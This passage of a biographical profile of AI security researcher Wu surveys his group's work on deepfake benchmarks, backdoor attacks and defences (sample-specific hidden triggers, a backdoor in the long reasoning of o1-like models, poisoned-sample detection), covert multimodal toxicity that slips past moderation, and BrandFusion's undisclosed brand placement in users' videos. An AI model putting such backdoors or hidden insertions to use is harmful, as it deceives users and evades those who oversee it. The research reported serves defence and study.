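Wu's group has also applied the BackdoorBench approach to deepfakes. In *DeepfakeBench* (2023), Yan, Zhang and colleagues found that research teams prepared their data differently, so detectors were given different inputs. They put 15 detectors and 9 datasets under one procedure. In *DeepfakeBench-MM* (2025), Zhao, Chen and colleagues extended this to video with sound. They made 1.1 million fakes from 100,000 real clips by combining 28 forgery methods, and tested 11 detectors on this collection and four others. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher fakeness score than a random real clip. Guessing gives 0.5. Nine of the detectors scored above 0.8 on the group's own collection, but none scored above 0.614 on another collection, AV-Deepfake1M. The detector that did best on the group's collection, with 0.994, scored 0.507 on AV-Deepfake1M.

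Detectors also struggle with fakes in circulation. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, in which open-source detectors lost about half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Wu also co-authored *Omni-Fake* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark aimed at this problem and led from the University of Liverpool. It has more than a million images, sound recordings and videos for training and testing, and over 200,000 others kept out of training to test detectors on unfamiliar fakes. The paper, published at CVPR 2026, also presents a detector that marks the altered part and explains its verdict in words.

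## Students, collaborators, honours and stated views on AI security

Younger researchers led most of the Shenzhen papers, usually with Wu as corresponding author. Mingli Zhu was first author of both Neural Polarizer papers, Zhiyuan Yan of DeepfakeBench, and Zihao Zhu of AdvChain. Some were Wu's students, and others were collaborators with different supervisors.

### The laboratories

In its early years, the group was also based off campus at the Secure Computing Lab of Big Data. According to Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data's *Laboratory for Big Data Security*, the lab opened in July 2020, a month before Wu left Tencent. He was its director by August 2021, when Shandong University announced his lecture.

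The lab set out to find security flaws in AI systems, work out why they exist, design attacks that exploit them, estimate the damage and then develop defences. Its backdoor research covers both attacks and defences. Early attackers put the same trigger on every poisoned image, which made it easier for defenders to find. In 2021 Yuezun Li, Wu and others used a neural network to hide a short text string as faint noise in each poisoned image, so the trigger differed from image to image.

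A year later Weixin Chen, Wu and Haoqian Wang published a way to find poisoned samples without looking for the trigger. They passed each training image x and a rotated or rescaled copy τ(x) through a backdoored network and computed ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖², where f(x) is the list of features the network extracts from x. This distance tends to be larger for poisoned images. The defender can then train a new network using only the labels of the clean-looking images, or make the old network unlearn the suspicious ones.

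The lab was still running in January 2024, when Zihao Zhu finished a research assistantship there. Its current status is unclear. Wu now describes himself as director of a different lab, the Longgang District Key Laboratory of Intelligent Digital Economy Security. Longgang is the Shenzhen district where the university has its campus. Judging only by its name, the lab may work on protecting online business. In March 2026, Wu also listed a second affiliation on a paper, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute.

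### Students and co-authors

Zihao Zhu names Wu as his doctoral supervisor. According to his published CV, Zhu began the doctorate in September 2021, after a master's degree in Beijing, and started an internship at Tencent AI Lab, Wu's former employer, in March 2024. His early papers were about programs that answer questions about pictures, and his later ones follow the group's move towards language models. In 2024 Zhu, Wu and others built a test of whether AI models that plan a robot's tasks detect physical dangers. In February 2025 they released a backdoor attack on the long reasoning of models like OpenAI's o1, and AdvChain followed in September.

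Zhiyuan Yan also names Wu as a former supervisor, and has since moved to Peking University for a doctorate under Li Yuan and Fanyang Mo. Yan continued to work with Wu after the move, and was first author of a paper on detecting AI-generated images at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with Wu and Li Yuan among the co-authors.

Shaokui Wei was a collaborator of Wu's rather than a student. SUFE's *Safeguarding AI* (2025), a notice from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics for a talk by Wei, lists Hongyuan Zha as Wei's supervisor and Wu as a collaborator from September 2021 to May 2024. Wei was in the final year of the doctorate at the time of the talk, in June 2025. Wei helped build BackdoorBench, shared first authorship of the first Neural Polarizer paper, and was first author of two other backdoor defences with Wu as corresponding author.

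Wei's case is a reason for caution about four other regular co-authors, since leading a paper with Wu as corresponding author doesn't make someone his student:

- Mingli Zhu was at the School of Data Science in 2024, according to the slides for *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*.
- Ruotong Wang led a 2025 paper on backdoors in models that generate video from text, and was still at the university in March 2026.
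- Mingda Zhang led a paper on detecting poisoned samples that ML Anthology's *Zhu, Zihao*, a publication list, places at ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference.
- Danni Yuan led a paper on the same problem at ICLR the year before.

All four probably belonged to Wu's group in the everyday sense, but their papers don't settle who supervised them.

### Long collaborations

Wu has worked with some senior researchers for much longer than a doctorate lasts. The dates below come mainly from dblp.

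| Collaborator | First joint paper | Latest joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Siwei Lyu | 2013 | Preprint, March 2026 |
| Bernard Ghanem | 2015 | Paper, 2021; conference tutorial, 2023 |
| Yanbo Fan | 2019 | Preprint, April 2025 |
| Li Liu | 2022 | Preprint, May 2025; journal papers, 2026 |

Wu's two 2026 journal papers with Li Liu first appeared as preprints in December 2023 and January 2024, so their collaboration is less recent than it looks from the journal dates. The dblp entry for Wu includes papers on humanoid robots and on a snake-like robot for inspecting a fusion reactor. Wu's own list has none of these, and they are probably by someone with the same name, so their authors shouldn't be counted among his collaborators.

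Ghanem was Wu's postdoctoral supervisor, and Fan was a colleague at Tencent AI Lab. Wu organised a tutorial on backdoors with Ghanem and Hasan Hammoud at ICCV, a large computer-vision conference, in Paris in October 2023. Wei was one of the speakers.

Wu's collaboration with Lyu, now at the State University of New York at Buffalo, is his longest and has changed subject the most. It began with grouping faces in videos, then moved to missing labels. In 2019 they and others used adversarial examples to protect people, altering photographs slightly so that face detectors would miss the faces. This makes it harder to collect pictures for training a deepfake program. DeepfakeBench followed in 2023.

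The partnership moved into new areas with two papers in early 2026. In *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs*, Guanzong Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for posts whose picture and text are each harmless but together mean something harmful. Their example is a photograph of white powder with a contact number, which can be a drug advertisement.

Their program builds one tree of associations from the picture and another from the text. A language model that can also read images suggests up to six associations for each idea, to a depth of four levels, and gives each a probability. White powder might lead to flour, and flour to cocaine. The program then compares ideas across the two trees, starting at the top, until it finds a pair that it recognises as harmful. The score for how well the meaning is hidden is

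c = 1 − p(picture) × p(text)

where each p is the product of the probabilities along the path to the harmful idea. Suppose the path from the powder to cocaine has a probability of 0.2, and the path from the number to a dealer's contact has 0.5. Then c = 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, a well-hidden message. If the program finds no harmful pair it sets c to 1, so the top score covers both innocent posts and harmful ones that it missed.

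To test the method, the team made 2,122 pairs of pictures and captions in ten categories of harm. One AI agent wrote an openly harmful scene, a second replaced the obvious clues with innocent objects, and others judged whether the meaning could still be worked out. People checked the results. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the pictures an average toxicity score of 0.0029 and the captions 0.000118, so a filter that looks at each separately would pass nearly all of them. The team reports that its method beat existing ones on both obvious and hidden cases. But AI wrote and drew the examples, so the results can't show how well the method would catch the codes real dealers use.

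The other paper, *BrandFusion* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proposes a way for companies that sell AI-generated video to earn money by placing brands in their users' videos. Five AI agents choose a brand, plan where to put it, rewrite the user's request, criticise the rewrite and learn from users' reactions. In one example, a user asks for a woman walking her dog in a city park. The first rewrite has the woman parking her BMW in the park. The critic rejects this because it changes the story, and the final version has a BMW parked beside the path.

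If the video model hasn't been trained well enough on a brand to draw it, the company trains a small add-on that produces the brand when its name appears in the request. The team tested the agents with 18 well-known brands and 15 requests for each. On three commercial video models, the brand appeared five to eight percentage points more often with the agents than with a single rewrite by a language model.

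This is close to the group's work on backdoors. Other researchers had used poisoned training data to make image generators add logos that nobody asked for. Zhu and colleagues distinguish their system from such attacks, which work without the user's knowledge. They require that the video stays faithful to the request, that viewers can recognise the brand and that it looks natural, but not that the user is told someone paid for the BMW. A company could add a notice, but without one the user would have much the same experience as with the attacks.

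### Honours and duties

Wu's clearest individual prize is the university's Young Researcher Award for 2023, which he announced in November 2024. In October 2023, IEEE, a large professional society for engineers, elected him a Senior Member, which is a membership grade rather than a prize for particular work.

Wu has taken on editorial duties that journals usually give to researchers whose judgement they trust. He became an associate editor of *Neurocomputing* in January 2021 and of *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, a journal close to his own subject, in September 2024. He became a Senior Area Editor at the latter in October 2025. Since 2021, the main machine-learning and vision conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, CVPR and AAAI, have repeatedly invited him to be an area chair, who oversees the reviews for a group of papers and recommends which to accept.

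By August 2021, Wu had led one research project funded by the National Natural Science Foundation of China and three funded wholly or partly by Tencent, according to Shandong University.

### Stated views on AI security

The abstract for Wu's 2021 lecture defines his field, adversarial machine learning, as the study of how "machine learning may make inconsistent actions with humans". The door camera is an example. A human guard would recognise a visitor with or without a yellow square, so when the square changes the network's answer, that answer differs from the guard's.

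The definition makes human judgement the standard, so it includes ordinary mistakes, where a network misreads a clear photograph even when no attacker is involved. It also works poorly for deepfakes, because people often can't tell a good fake from a real recording, and a detector that agreed with them would miss the same fakes.

In the two surveys, Wu argues for studying attacks and defences across all five stages of a model's life. The attack survey was originally named after the three kinds of attack, but its title referred to the lifecycle by the time the *International Journal of Computer Vision* accepted it in August 2025. *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* accepted the companion survey of defences the following month. Wu says the shared scheme makes it easier to see how different defences are related and to match them to attacks. This is mainly a view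 about how researchers should organise their field, but it also matters in practice, since a company that checks only its training data leaves the other four stages unexamined.

The Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data describes its Secure Computing Lab in broader terms, as committed to AI that is "safe, credible, reliable, and controllable" and "truly benefits mankind". The institute's description is weak evidence of Wu's own views. The tasks listed beside "controllable" are about security flaws and malicious attackers, so the word may not refer to the fear that people will lose control of advanced AI.

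Wu's other talks have also been technical. He gave keynotes on attacks and defences in deep learning in 2019 and on deepfake detection in June 2025, and he started a seminar series on AI security and privacy in May 2021. He also wrote *Safety at Scale*, a 2025 survey of the safety of large models and AI agents, with several dozen co-authors, and it is impossible to tell which parts are his. None of this is good evidence of his views on AI regulation or the risk of human extinction.
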